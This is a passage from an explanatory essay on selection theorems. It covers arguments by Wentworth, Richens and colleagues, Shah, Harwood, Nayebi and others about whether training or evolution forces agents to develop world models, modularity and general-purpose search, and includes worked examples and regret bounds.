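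Wentworth uses breadth to argue for separate modules. Suppose that one part of a network has 1,000 parameters but affects the rest only through ten numbers. Many changes to those parameters won't change the ten numbers, so they won't hurt the network's performance. Organisms do seem to be modular. For example, biologists can turn a fly's antennae into legs by manipulating specific genes. In simulations, modular systems evolved when the goals varied in a modular way. But the experimenters chose those goals, so the simulations don't show that natural environments vary like this. Wentworth expects that they do, because he thinks distant parts of the world mostly affect each other through simple summaries. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, suggested that modular body plans might have evolved for nearly the opposite reason, because they let a small mutation make a large and sometimes useful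 change, such as an extra body segment.

Wentworth also supports the link between breadth and modules with a calculation, but it points the wrong way. For a system with two parameters, he considers the determinant

f₁₁f₂₂ − f₁₂²,

where f₁₁ and f₂₂ measure how sharply performance curves as each parameter changes, and f₁₂ measures how much the parameters interact. The determinant is largest when they don't interact, and he concludes that the peak is broadest then. But a larger determinant means a narrower peak, since the area in which performance stays close to its maximum is proportional to one over the determinant's square root. If f₁₁ and f₂₂ both have a size of 1 and the interaction rises from 0 to 0.8, the determinant falls from 1 to 0.36 and the area grows by two thirds. The peak is broader because an error in one parameter can now cancel an error in the other. The argument from narrow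 connections between modules doesn't depend on this calculation.

### The compression argument

Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, argues that efficient planners search without generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones. A busy person planning a trip to the grocery store, for example, starts with the calendar, because time is their scarcest resource, and then picks a store near wherever they will be. Many people had doubted that training would produce search at all because they pictured a system that generates and discards complete plans, which is very inefficient.

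The shopper is using a heuristic, a rule of thumb that narrows down the options. One general way to produce a heuristic is to ignore most of a problem's constraints, solve what is left, and use that solution as a guide to the full problem. In a maze, for example, a planner can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit to decide which corridors to try first. A planner can often reuse the same heuristic for many different goals.

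General-purpose search is "retargetable", meaning it accepts many different goals, so it can also break a problem into subproblems. For example, to find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first use the same procedure to find a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento.

Wentworth's argument that selection favours such a procedure can be set out as follows:

1. To perform well, a system must solve a wide variety of problems.
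2. Among systems that perform about equally well, training and evolution favour the more compact ones.
3. A few general procedures take up less space than many specialised ones that solve the same problems. In particular, a search procedure can be much shorter than a list of the plans it would find.
4. Problems often break down into smaller problems of the same kind, so one retargetable search that can call itself is more compact than a search with a fixed goal plus separate methods for the smaller problems.
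5. The system's architecture is flexible enough to represent such a search.
6. Therefore, training and evolution favour retargetable, general-purpose search.

The main empirical premise is that selection favours compactness. It concerns what learning processes do, so we can't establish it by thinking about search. Wentworth assumes that the problems are varied enough, but this is also an empirical question, and the answer differs between environments. If they aren't varied enough, selection for compactness can favour a simpler rule over search. In mazes without loops, for example, the left-wall rule is shorter than a planner and works just as well.

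Wentworth supports the compactness premise by counting the ways to implement a policy. Suppose a network has ten parameters with ten possible values each. If a policy depends on only three of them, the other seven can take any values, which leaves 10 million ways to implement it. A policy that depends on six parameters has only 10,000. Choosing parameters at random would therefore produce the compact policy a thousand times as often. Gradient descent doesn't sample parameters at random, so this argument makes the premise plausible but doesn't establish it.

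Ivan Vendrov, who had previously argued that gradient descent does not select for search, disputed the premise in the comments. He said the standard explanation for why large networks generalise is that training penalises large parameter values, which isn't the same as favouring short descriptions. He also argued that if most parameters were free to vary, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size. He said in 2022 that they could only roughly halve it before its performance fell dramatically.

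Lucius Bushnaq replied that a policy could be very easy to find even if only half of the directions in which its parameters can change were free. The free directions might also be combinations of many parameters, in which case deleting individual parameters would not free up space. His calculations suggested that optima are broader when a network uses fewer independent features, which would make breadth a kind of simplicity. Vendrov agreed that a rough equivalence between small parameter values and short descriptions would matter a lot to his view, but Bushnaq wasn't sure his own measure was the same as description length.

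Despite this disagreement, Vendrov said the post had made him substantially more inclined to expect search, because general methods for producing heuristics exist. He thought the argument from breaking problems down applied only to networks that feed their output back into themselves. Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, do not do this within a single pass. However, a language model that writes out intermediate steps and then reads them does run the same network repeatedly, which makes this restriction less serious.

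Thane Ruthenis added a reason, independent of compactness, to expect search. Agents in the real world often face situations unlike any they have met before, so they can't have memorised the right response. If failure is fatal, there is direct pressure to be able to solve new problems. Ruthenis thought something similar happens in machine learning when developers don't repeat training examples. Wentworth agreed that this was important and that his post had missed it.

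### Why training might force a world model

Richens and colleagues use their theorem to suggest how world models emerge in training. An agent can only minimise its regret across a variety of training tasks by learning an implicit world model, which could then help it with tasks it never trained on. They think this may explain why large models acquire abilities nobody trained them to have.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. They argue against the view, made famous by the roboticist Rodney Brooks in 1991, that the world is its own best model and intelligent behaviour can come from simple loops of perception and action. Developers can still train an agent without giving it an explicit model or telling it to build one. But if the agent learns to achieve a wide range of long-term goals, its policy will contain a model anyway. They infer that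 training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment, and may be impossible where nobody can learn such a model.

Their experiment gives some support to the claim about training. They trained small agents on records of random behaviour in an artificial environment. Agents with longer records could handle longer goals while keeping their average regret at or below 0.04, and the models recovered from these agents were more accurate. But every agent failed completely at some goals, however long its record was, so more training moved the agents towards the theorem's condition without any of them satisfying it. The experiment also tested the agents on the kind of goals that the theorem requires, so it doesn't show whether ordinary training tasks would move agents towards the condition.

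Richens and colleagues extend the argument to animals. Biologists have proposed that uncertain resources or complex social lives drove the evolution of advanced cognition. The theorem needs only a solitary agent that finds its way around and makes simple choices between two courses of action. If a risk of death forced an animal to get such choices right without repeated attempts, it would need low regret and hence a world model. Richens and colleagues argue that this could explain a wide range of cognitive abilities without any special environmental or social factors.

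But an animal that has only one attempt may belong to a lineage that has had millions. If crossing a river has always been more dangerous than going around it, natural selection can produce an inherited aversion to crossing rivers. The animal then makes the right choice the first time without knowing how likely it is to drown. Choosing well would require a detailed model only if the animal faced many such choices with different odds. Natural selection also depends on how well an animal does relative to its rivals, whereas regret measures how far it falls short of the best possible policy. An animal that survives half as often as it could will still spread its genes if its rivals survive even less often.

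### From a better policy to the one that selection finds

Selection theorems generally have the same gap. A typical one shows that for any policy without a certain structure, there is a better policy. *Selection Theorems* adds that we would therefore expect selection to favour the better policy, "all else equal". *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, a survey of such results, acknowledges that they usually address only implicitly which agents selection will produce.

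All else is often not equal. For example, the vertebrate eye has a blind spot because its nerve fibres pass in front of the retina and leave through a hole in it. Octopus eyes have no such hole, but vertebrates never evolved this better arrangement. The better policy may also need more time or energy to compute, which is left out of a theorem based only on the results of decisions. If the improvement matters only in rare situations, selection may be too weak to favour it. Wentworth's emphasis on broad and robust optima is meant to address these problems, but he still has to show that policies with agent structure occupy the broadest optima, and he has only the informal arguments above to support this.

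In a discussion of the agent structure problem, Alex Flint imagined a computer that sends out simple robots every day to collect some resource, then makes more of the kinds that collected the most. This process gradually gets better at collecting the resource, though it is hard to say where its world model or its plans are. Flint then imagined that the computer learned to predict how well each kind of robot would do, and searched for the best kind before building any. It would improve much faster and would clearly have both a world model and a search process. The example shows that agent structure can be very useful. But a designer adds that structure in Flint's story, so the example gives no reason to think that the original process would have found it.

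Wentworth is critical of the best-known selection theorems, the coherence theorems. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised their use as follows: agents that never waste resources can be represented as maximising expected utility, and we will tend to build agents that don't waste resources. Wentworth replied that the argument was sound but that the theorems had "major problems in their implicit assumptions". He was more interested in applying the same reasoning to evolution, where it predicts that humans maximise expected utility, and he doesn't think they do. When Shah revised his summary to say that many of the theorems wrongly assume humans have no internal state, Wentworth added that trained agents often have internal state too. Shah thought that coherence arguments imply nothing about goals without a further assumption, such as the existence of a resource that the agent doesn't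 value for its own sake.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed Wentworth to a post he had co-written about the different kinds of goals an agent might have. The post contained no selection theorem, but Wentworth thought it covered the possible kinds better than his own sketch. It matters which kinds a theorem allows for, because the coherence theorems cover only goals about outcomes the agent can bet on. Wentworth thinks human goals are about things in our own models of the world, such as other people's wellbeing, and we can't bet directly on those.

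Financial markets are his clearest counterexample. As he explains on AXRP, it is extremely hard to make money by exploiting a market's mistakes, so the coherence theorems imply that a market should have a utility function. But even an ideal market needn't have one, because its preferences can depend on its history. Suppose that some traders always keep two thirds of their wealth in Apple shares and the rest in Google, and the others do the reverse. The market holds 150 shares of each company. If the two groups are equally rich, an Apple share costs the same as a Google share. If earlier trades have left the first group with all the wealth, an Apple share costs twice as much. The market will therefore accept different trades in the two cases, even though it holds the same shares.

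This supports Wentworth's diagnosis that the theorem is at fault, since the market avoids exploitation, as the theorem assumes, but lacks the structure it predicts. The diagnosis is less certain for humans, who sometimes waste money through inconsistent choices. For them, the theorem's assumptions may be wrong, or evolution may never have produced the consistency the theorem requires, or both.

### Whether structure becomes clearer with capability

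Current neural networks don't look much like a world model connected to a planner. Holders of this view reply that the structure should become clearer as systems become more capable. Wentworth regards an ideal agent as a limiting case that real agents approach. He expects humans to be closer to it than *E. coli*, and both to be much closer than a rock. A messy network might then be at an early point on the same path.

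DragonGod, a pseudonymous reviewer of *Selection Theorems*, considered this a major attraction of Wentworth's programme. If a theorem describes what happens in the limit of selection, it should describe systems better as they grow. The reviewer compared such theorems to computer science results that hold on any hardware. For example, any method that sorts ten items by comparing pairs needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, because there are 3,628,800 possible orders and each comparison can at best halve the number remaining.

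That result applies at a definite size, but a theorem about the limit may not. A program that takes 1,000 × n × log₂ n steps to sort n items is faster than one that takes n² steps only for lists of more than about 13,700 items. Knowing only which program is faster in the limit wouldn't tell us which to use for a list of 5,000. Similarly, a proof that networks develop agent structure in the limit would not tell us how much of it today's networks have.

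Making networks larger may also weaken one of the original reasons to expect search. A small network might need a general procedure because it has no room for thousands of specialised rules, but a larger one has more room. For large networks, the argument has to rely on a preference for compact solutions even when space is plentiful, or on problems so new that no stored rule applies. DragonGod had a different worry, that highly capable systems might not be agents at all, and cited language models without further training as powerful systems that don't fit the usual picture of an agent.

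The view is also hard to falsify. If a capable system lacks the predicted structure, defenders of the view can say that the system isn't capable enough yet. They can also say that the theory of ideal agents needs correcting, which is how Wentworth responded to the example of markets. Both replies are reasonable, but together they could accommodate almost any observation. The view would be easier to test if it predicted how much structure a system should have at a given size and level of performance. Altair's function ε was meant to specify this amount, but his formalism leaves the function undefined.

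## The view that the conditions exist only in the proofs

Sceptics can accept that the theorems are correct and still doubt that they describe anything training or evolution produces. Nobody has developed this view as fully as Wentworth developed his. The sceptical arguments are scattered across several works, some by people who prove such theorems themselves.

### Goals that reward failure

Harwood and colleagues find the 2025 theorem's goals unnatural partly because of the formal language and partly because, as they describe it, succeeding at the goals is equivalent to modelling the environment's individual transition probabilities. If that is right, the theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion, since an agent that can answer enough questions about probabilities must know them. Cifuentes similarly notes that the goals depend on nothing in the environment except the one probability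 in question, which is why even the blindfolded robot could do well by judging the odds and then wandering at random.

A commuter who wants to get to work by nine takes the bus because it is usually on time, and takes the train if the bus doesn't come. To turn this into a goal like those in the proof, we would have to offer her two ways to win over fifty mornings of taking the bus. With a red scarf on, she would win if the bus was on time at most 30 times, and with a blue scarf, she would win if it was on time more than 30 times. She would have to choose the scarf before the first morning and could never switch to the train, and with the red scarf she would want the bus to be late. To get to work, she only needs to know that the bus is more reliable than the train, and if she is wrong she can change her mind the next day.

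Some natural goals require even less knowledge. The cleaning robot from earlier had to clean two rooms and return to its charger, with no deadline. Because every state is reachable from every other, a robot that acts at random will eventually do all this with probability 1, so it has zero regret on this goal despite knowing nothing about the house. Knowledge of the odds starts to matter when a chance event can ruin the goal, for example when a throw must go in at the next step.

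The best reply is that the proof needs only a small subset of the goals, and Richens and colleagues think many other subsets would work, including quite different kinds of tasks. Some of their examples are more familiar. A maintenance robot can either carry out a series of repairs, each of which must succeed, or look for an engineer. A doctor can try to diagnose a patient or refer them to a specialist. Animals and machines often have to make risky choices between two courses of action.

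But a set of realistic choices may not be enough. Suppose the maintenance robot has two tools. Each step succeeds with probability 0.9 with the first tool and 0.81 with the second, but some repairs take fewer steps with the second. Since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, one step with the second tool is as risky as two with the first. A robot that knows only this equivalence will always choose the safer repair, however many steps each one takes. It would make the same choices if the probabilities were 0.5 and 0.25, or 0.99 and about 0.98. So even if it chose perfectly between all such repairs, an observer could not recover either probability from its choices.

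The goals in the proof avoid this problem by sometimes counting a failure as a success, which makes them seem artificial but also makes them informative. If a robot must choose between a run of successes and a run of failures with the same tool, it has to know how the probability of success compares with the probability of failure. The two add up to 1, so this comparison reveals how large each one is.

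An agent with varied goals might still want both results at different times. A farmer wants rain after sowing and dry weather at harvest. Suppose he can compare both a run of wet days and a run of dry days with some third risk, such as relying on an old pump for several days. His choices would then reveal the chance of rain, even though he never bets on rain against dry weather. The reply therefore works best for agents whose goals are so varied that the same outcome can ruin one goal and achieve another. Whether any natural set of tasks has this property is an open question, and Richens and colleagues leave the search for simple "universal" tasks to future work.

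Harwood and colleagues calculate how much a policy reveals about its environment if it maximises a single reward that depends on the environment's state. The policy assigns one action to each state, so with n states and m actions there are mⁿ possible policies. They treat all environments as equally likely before the policy is known. Swapping the labels on the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, so each policy is best in an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is best therefore leaves 1/mⁿ of the possible environments, which is n log₂ m bits of information.

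For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. Such an environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy carries about a fortieth of a bit for each. Being optimal for a natural goal therefore requires some knowledge of the world, but far too little to predict what follows from each action. Each further reward could add at most another 46 bits, so an agent would need to be optimal for at least 41 different rewards to carry one bit per probability. This supports the sceptics about systems with a single goal, but it also suggests that a world model comes from having many goals, even ordinary ones.

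### Environments without second chances

The proof relies on the robot being able to return to the line after every throw. Suppose instead that it has to cross a frozen pond, and walks back around the edge after each crossing. The ice holds with probability 0.9. If the ice breaks, the robot sinks, and no action can get it out.

An observer offers the robot the usual choices, with ten crossings. The robot can succeed by stepping left and then having the ice hold at most k times, or by stepping right and having it hold more than k times. It can attempt all ten crossings only if the ice holds for the first nine, so the only possible totals are ten, with a chance of about 0.35, and nine, with a chance of about 0.04. For k from 0 to 8, stepping left can't succeed, so a perfect robot steps right. It also steps right when k is 9, because 0.35 is greater than 0.04. It first steps left when k is 10,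 because the ice can't hold more than ten times in ten crossings. The observer divides this k by the number of crossings, gets 1, and concludes that the ice never breaks.

The observer would reach the same conclusion if the ice held with probability 0.6. Only the choice at k = 9 depends on the ice, and it shows only whether the last crossing is more likely to succeed than fail. If the ice held with probability 0.1, the robot would first step left at k = 9, and the observer's estimate would be 0.9.

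On the pond, the proof fails at the claim that the best chance of success is a binomial probability. Richens and colleagues can treat the tries as independent repetitions because they first show that some policy returns the agent to any chosen state with probability 1, but no policy can guarantee a return on the pond.

The robot may still need to know how strong the ice is to be good at every goal. The observer could ask it to choose between crossing safely r times in a row and sinking on the first attempt, which has a probability of 0.1. A perfect robot would choose to cross when r is 21, because 0.9²¹ is about 0.11, and to sink when r is 22, because 0.9²² is just under 0.1. From these two choices, the observer could infer that the probability of a safe crossing is between about 0.897 and 0.901. The theorem's conclusion can still hold when an action is irreversible, but in this case the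 agent must be good at destroying itself on request. Irreversible actions therefore strengthen the objection about artificial goals, because natural selection would hardly favour that skill and a developer would rarely have a reason to train it.

Environments also change. Suppose the robot's throwing arm wears out during a game, so that its chance of a basket falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.5. The observer would recover an average of about 0.7, which is correct only around the middle of the game. If rest restores the arm, the best chance of success also depends on how slowly the robot walks back to the line. The proof can leave out the return journey only because it assumes that the probabilities never change.

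Richens and colleagues expect the demands on an agent to be even greater in realistic environments, where it sees only part of the state or where the past affects what happens next. If nobody can feasibly model the environment in advance, they add, an agent would have to keep learning, and could learn only as fast as it could interact with the environment. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a messy world makes knowledge unnecessary. But it only describes what a competent agent would need, and the sceptic doubts that any system is that competent.

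In the mathematics, the agent is also outside its environment. The policy has no body, uses no energy and stays the same whatever happens around it. Real agents are "embedded", meaning they are part of the world they act on, which limits what they can know. Suppose an environment has a million possible states, each of which includes the contents of the agent's memory. The memory can then have at most a million configurations, which is about 20 bits, while storing one separate bit about each state would take a million bits.

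An embedded agent can therefore have a complete model of its environment only if the environment is regular enough to have a very short description. Defenders of the theorem can reply that a useful model leaves out most of the detail. A household robot could model rooms, doors and furniture without modelling its own circuits. The theorem would then apply to this coarser description if the description contains enough information to determine the probabilities of what happens next. This has to be checked for each environment, and it could fail for the robot if its motor is worn or its battery is flat, because the description leaves these out.

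### The world as its own model

In the early decades of AI, engineers often wrote explicit representations of the world into their systems. Harwood and colleagues credit Brooks with an influential argument that these representations were ineffective and unnecessary. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), Brooks proposed replacing them with the simple loop of perception and action mentioned earlier.

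A robot that has to leave a crowded room, for example, could predict where everyone will walk and plan a path between them. It could also head for the door and turn aside whenever somebody comes close. The second method needs no predictions, and it still works if somebody moves a chair, because the robot keeps looking at the room instead of relying on a stored map that can be out of date.

The goals in the 2025 proof give the agent no chance to benefit from looking again. The robot must bet on the number of baskets before its first throw and cannot change the bet afterwards. If it could wait until the end to step left or right, it would win every time without knowing its chance of scoring. Many everyday decisions can wait, or are easy to correct. Brooks's argument is therefore strongest for tasks with quick feedback and minor mistakes, and much weaker for the frozen pond, where the feedback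 arrives too late to be useful.

The usual reply is that a system without an explicit model may still have an implicit one, and Harwood and colleagues point out that Brooks's argument doesn't rule this out. The 46 bits in their own calculation are for a reactive agent, which takes one fixed action in each state and never makes a prediction.

But Brooks argued that an agent can behave intelligently without an explicit representation, and such an agent could still have an implicit model in this sense. The theorem shows that an observer could work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Brooks and Richens and colleagues disagree about how hard such an agent is to build. Brooks's approach is meant to avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works, which Richens and colleagues consider unavoidable for a general agent.

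Richens and colleagues concede that agents trained without explicit models have largely borne out Brooks's view by generalising across many tasks. They also note that people handle many new situations by using quick rules of thumb or comparing them with familiar ones, and that careful planning is not always desirable. They maintain only that an agent's ability to learn how the world works limits how well it can generalise.

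### Every behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) raises a different objection to the coherence theorems, that their conclusion rules out no behaviour. Shah expects powerful agents to appear coherent to us, because a superintelligent agent could spot any failure of coherence that we could. But he argues that this doesn't show whether they pursue goals, because any behaviour maximises some utility function.

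A robot that only twitches maximises expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to every history in which it twitches at each step and 0 to every other history. The same construction works for any deterministic policy, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* applies it to any observed history. Since a twitching robot isn't pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense, coherence can't imply goal-directed behaviour.

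One response, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that the argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence depends on the preferences a system actually has, so pressure to be coherent does affect its behaviour. Suppose a robot prefers the kitchen to the hall, the hall to the study and the study to the kitchen. It will keep moving between them until its battery runs out. We can invent a utility function for which this is ideal, but if the robot also wants to save its battery, it has a reason to change. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes an earlier step, the claim that there are theorems showing that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid choosing strategies worse than the alternatives.

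Shah's trick works only if we can choose the utility function after seeing the behaviour. The 2025 theorem doesn't allow this, because its goals concern specified states and actions and are fixed before the agent acts. If we ask the twitching robot to go to the kitchen, it never arrives, so its regret on that goal is 1 whatever utility function we attribute to it. Harwood and colleagues also fix the reward in advance, so Shah's argument doesn't make either result empty.

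The 2025 theorem assumes that an agent is good at achieving the goals it receives, and gives no reason to expect a system to have goals of its own. A taxi driver who can take any passenger anywhere must know the city, but this doesn't tell us where the driver would like to go. The theorem can therefore support the claim about a world model, but not the claim that an agent must represent what it prefers.

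The freedom to choose goals can also return when we apply the theorem to an organism or a network. If we credit *E. coli* with whatever goals it achieves, its regret will always be low. To avoid this, we have to use the goals the system was selected for, such as a high training score, or survival and reproduction. These usually depend on results in the world, and selection for results will tend to eliminate a robot that drives in circles, even though some strange utility function rates it highly. That is a good reason to expect systems that steer towards outcomes, but it comes from facts about selection, and the coherence theorems add little to it.

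### Whether "agent" is the right category

The wiki page *Selection Theorems* defines selection theorems only in terms of agents. DragonGod, the page's most recent editor, has argued that this is too narrow because optimisation also produces things that aren't agents. Brains, trained networks and sorting algorithms are all products of some kind of optimisation. Describing a calculator as an agent that wants to display correct answers wouldn't help us predict what it does or understand how it works. DragonGod's earlier example, language models without further training, is part of the same objection.

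DragonGod would prefer theorems about "artifacts", meaning anything that an optimisation process produces. Some would describe the properties that tend to result from selecting for a given objective, and others would describe the objectives that could have produced a given artifact. Agent structure would then be a possible conclusion of a theorem instead of part of its subject matter.

The existing category is already quite loose in practice. The wiki's own example is a result about systems with internal state, which can behave like a group of subagents with several utility functions. Such a system never settles for an option if another would be better for one subagent and worse for none. If such a group counts as an agent, the word excludes less than it seems to. Richens and colleagues use "agent" even more loosely, for any rule that turns goals and histories into actions, so their proof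 doesn't depend on the usual picture of an agent.

Still, their theorem applies only to systems that accept goals and act on an environment. A model that only predicts text has no goals to fall short of, so it has no regret in the theorem's sense. The theorem may apply once developers train the model further to carry out tasks, but it can't show whether prediction alone would have produced the same structure. DragonGod's broader theorems would cover both stages of training, but they would also cover the calculator. Without further conditions on what the process selects for, they couldn't show that an artifact contains a world model or a planner.

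## The view that only the structure a task tests is forced

A third view, between these two, is that the conditions hold by degrees. A set of tasks forces a system to keep the distinctions that those tasks test, and no others. A hotel's night porter has to recognise the guests, but he can do his job perfectly without knowing what is in the soup. If the manager also wants him to warn guests about allergies, he has to know the soup's ingredients. On this view, the question of whether competence requires a world model is too vague, because the answer depends on which tasks the system does well and how well it does them.

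Nayebi has developed this position in the most mathematical detail. The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues requires a system to do well at every goal up to some depth. Nayebi assumes only that the system does well on average, and allows it to act at random and to see only part of its environment.

### Prediction as a bet

Nayebi's proofs turn every prediction into a bet with two sides. Suppose a robot has to bet on whether it will rain this afternoon, and the chance of rain is 0.75. It wins three times in four if it bets on rain and once in four if it bets against. Let w be the probability that it makes the worse bet, and let m, the margin, be the distance between the chance of rain and one half. The robot's regret is then

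δ = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

Here m is 0.25 and the fraction is 2/3, so a robot that always bets against rain has a regret of 2/3.

The formula also limits how often a robot with low regret can make the worse bet. For a regret of 0.02, the limits are:

| Chance that the better bet wins | Regret from always making the worse bet | How often the robot can make the worse bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 51% |
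| 0.6 | 0.33 | 6% |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 2% |

When the odds are nearly even, a robot can choose by tossing a coin and still have low regret, because the worse choice is almost as good as the better one. When one side is much more likely, the robot has to choose it nearly every time to keep regret low. Since w is a probability, the formula already covers agents that act at random. Many learning algorithms, including the widely used PPO, train such agents, whose policies sample actions from a learned distribution.

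### What good average performance guarantees

For agents that see everything, Nayebi uses the throwing game from the 2025 proof, in which stepping right is a bet on more than k baskets. The assumptions about the environment are the same, but the observer interprets the agent's answers differently. In the original proof, one bad mistake at k = 0 could ruin the estimate.

Nayebi's observer adds up the robot's probabilities of stepping right over all values of k, subtracts one half, and divides by the number of throws. With ten throws and P = 0.3, a perfect robot steps right when k is 0, 1 or 2, so the estimate is 2.5/10, or 0.25. A robot that makes the mistake at k = 0 gives a poor estimate of 0.15, but with 400 throws the same mistake would change the estimate by only 1/400.

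Suppose that the agent's average regret is at most δ̄ when every combination of state, action, next state and k is equally likely. If n is the number of tries, the average error in the estimated transition probabilities is at most

t/√n + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/n,

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

We can choose any γ between 0 and one half to separate the bets with a margin below γ, which are close to coin flips, from the rest. The proof allows the agent to get every near coin flip wrong, and the term t/√n accounts for these errors. On the other bets, regret limits how many mistakes the agent can make, and the term δ̄/c accounts for those. A larger γ reduces the second term but increases the first, because more bets then count as near coin flips.

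With γ = 0.25, t is about 1.73 and c is 2/3. If n is 400 and δ̄ is 0.02, the two main terms are 1.73/20 ≈ 0.087 and 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.03, for a total of about 0.117. The last term is roughly 3.5/n in the proof, which adds less than 0.01. The agent's policy must therefore encode the transition probabilities to within about 0.13 on average, even if the agent fails completely at some goals.

However, an average error of this size may carry very little information. The probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1, so with 20 states they average 0.05. Someone who had never seen the agent could guess zero for every transition and be off by only 0.05 on average. Nayebi also gives a sharper bound that accounts for how small the probabilities are. In this example it is about 0.077, still above the 0.05 error from guessing zero. The bound would fall to about 0.038 with 10,000 tries.

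The bound is loose, and a robot that ignores its goals can also meet the condition. A robot that always steps left is in effect betting that every result is rare, and most results are. It makes the wrong choice only when k is below the typical number of successes, so its average regret is at most about 0.05 with 20 states and about 0.01 with 100. In the larger environment, it therefore satisfies the condition that δ̄ is at most 0.02, whereas a worst-case bound would exclude it. Averaging makes the condition easier for real systems to meet, but if most of the bets have nearly certain outcomes, systems with no knowledge of their environment can easily meet it too.

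### Neither coin flips nor foregone conclusions

Nayebi deals with foregone conclusions directly when extending the argument to partial observability. The agent now bets on what it will see. A "test" is a sequence of actions and a possible result, such as turning left, walking ten steps and seeing the exit. The agent bets on whether the result will happen, the actions then run automatically, and the agent wins if it was right.

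The theorem requires that, for some margin γ, at least a fixed share of the bets strongly favour "yes" and at least the same share strongly favour "no". A weather forecaster in a desert could say "no rain" every day with almost no regret. If the chance of rain were at least 0.75 on 30% of days and at most 0.25 on another 30%, a forecaster who never changed the forecast would have a regret of at least 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2.

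If a share s of the bets are clear, meaning they have a margin of at least γ, the agent's average probability of choosing the wrong side on those bets is at most δ̄/(s × c). With δ̄ = 0.02, γ = 0.25 and s = 0.6, this bound is 5%, so the agent must be able to tell which of the two results is likelier in nearly all the clear bets. If only 3% of the bets are clear, the bound is 100% and the theorem guarantees nothing about the agent's choices on them.

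The agent in these tests only makes predictions, because somebody else has chosen its actions. Nayebi argues that this loses no generality, since any agent could privately commit to one of two plans before acting. But the sceptics' objection to the goals in the 2025 proof applies here too, because the theorem assumes an agent that is already good at answering questions about the future. The theorem adds a measure of how much prediction a given level of performance requires. It doesn't show that steering towards outcomes involves tests like these.

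### Why fair bets hide the odds

Even a perfect record on these bets doesn't reveal everything the agent would need to know to forecast probabilities. Nayebi proves this with an example that works like a sealed box containing either a red ball or a blue one, with red likelier. Once someone opens the box, the ball stays in view forever. We can ask the agent to bet on red, blue, either or neither, and the best answer is the same whether the chance of red is 0.6 or 0.9. The agent only needs to know that red is likelier, so an observer can't infer from its answers how much likelier red is.

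In the throwing game, the observer can find out how large P is by asking about the total from many throws, but the box allows only one draw. Nayebi calls the list of probabilities for all tests the "predictive state". The proof's fair bets, which pay the same on both sides, aren't enough to recover it.

The solution is to offer the agent other gambles with known odds. Suppose it can either bet on red or enter one of ten lotteries, whose chances of winning are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. A perfect agent prefers the box to six of the lotteries if the chance of red is 0.6, and to nine if it is 0.9. The observer divides by ten and recovers the probability. With K lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the mean squared error is at most

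2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

For K = 10 and δ̄ = 0.02, this is 0.0425, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.21. Guaranteeing a typical error of 0.05 would require an average regret close to 0.001, even with very many lotteries.

An observer has to repeat this procedure for every test. Nayebi shows that the observer can instead recover the rule for how predictions should change after each action and observation, under further assumptions that include new predictions being a linear function of old ones. Nayebi thinks these assumptions can hold in restricted settings where the system goes through a finite workflow and can start again.

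There are some distinctions that no bet could force an agent to make. Suppose that two treatments each cure half of all patients. It could be that the same half would recover with either treatment, or that each patient would recover with only one of them. The chance of recovery after each treatment is the same in both cases, so a doctor can choose perfectly without knowing which is true. Nayebi concludes that performing well can require an agent to know what an action is likely to do, but does not generally require it to know what would have happened to the same patient after a different action.

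### What memory must keep apart

The most interesting of Nayebi's theorems concerns memory. Suppose the robot in the building with two identical-looking junctions must bet on whether it will find the exit if it turns left. The chance is 0.75 at the first junction and 0.25 at the second. If the robot's memory is in the same state at both, it must bet "yes" with the same probability at both. Whatever that probability is, the robot's average regret over the two junctions is at least 1/3, because any change that helps at one junction hurts equally at the other.

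In general, take pairs of histories that end with the same observation. Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen pair and test have two properties: the memory treats the two histories alike, and the test calls for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least γ. The agent's average regret over the pairs is then at least

q × c/2.

With γ = 0.25 and q = 0.3, this comes to 0.3 × (2/3)/2 = 0.1. At the same γ, an agent with an average regret of 0.02 can have a q of at most 0.06. The theorem applies to any kind of memory, whether or not anyone designed it to represent the world. It doesn't cover Cifuentes's blindfolded robot, because Nayebi's tests refer to what the agent sees and the robot's goals referred to the true state of the environment.

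Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, reach a similar conclusion for agents that choose their own actions. Their agent must act in several versions of an environment without being told which version it is in. If the same actions are best in two versions, in every state and for every goal, the agent can treat them as one, even if their transition probabilities differ. For example, a delivery robot doesn't need to know whether a bridge is open on 90% or 80% of days if it should try the bridge first in either case. But if the best actions at some unavoidable point are completely different in the two versions, and a wrong choice lowers performance enough, a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between them.

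They give a bound on how much the memory must differ between the two versions. Suppose every good policy reaches a fork, a wrong turn lowers the result by 1, and the agent falls short of the best possible result by at most 0.1 in each version. If we ignore discounting, the total variation distance between the memory's probability distributions in the two versions must be at least 0.8. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

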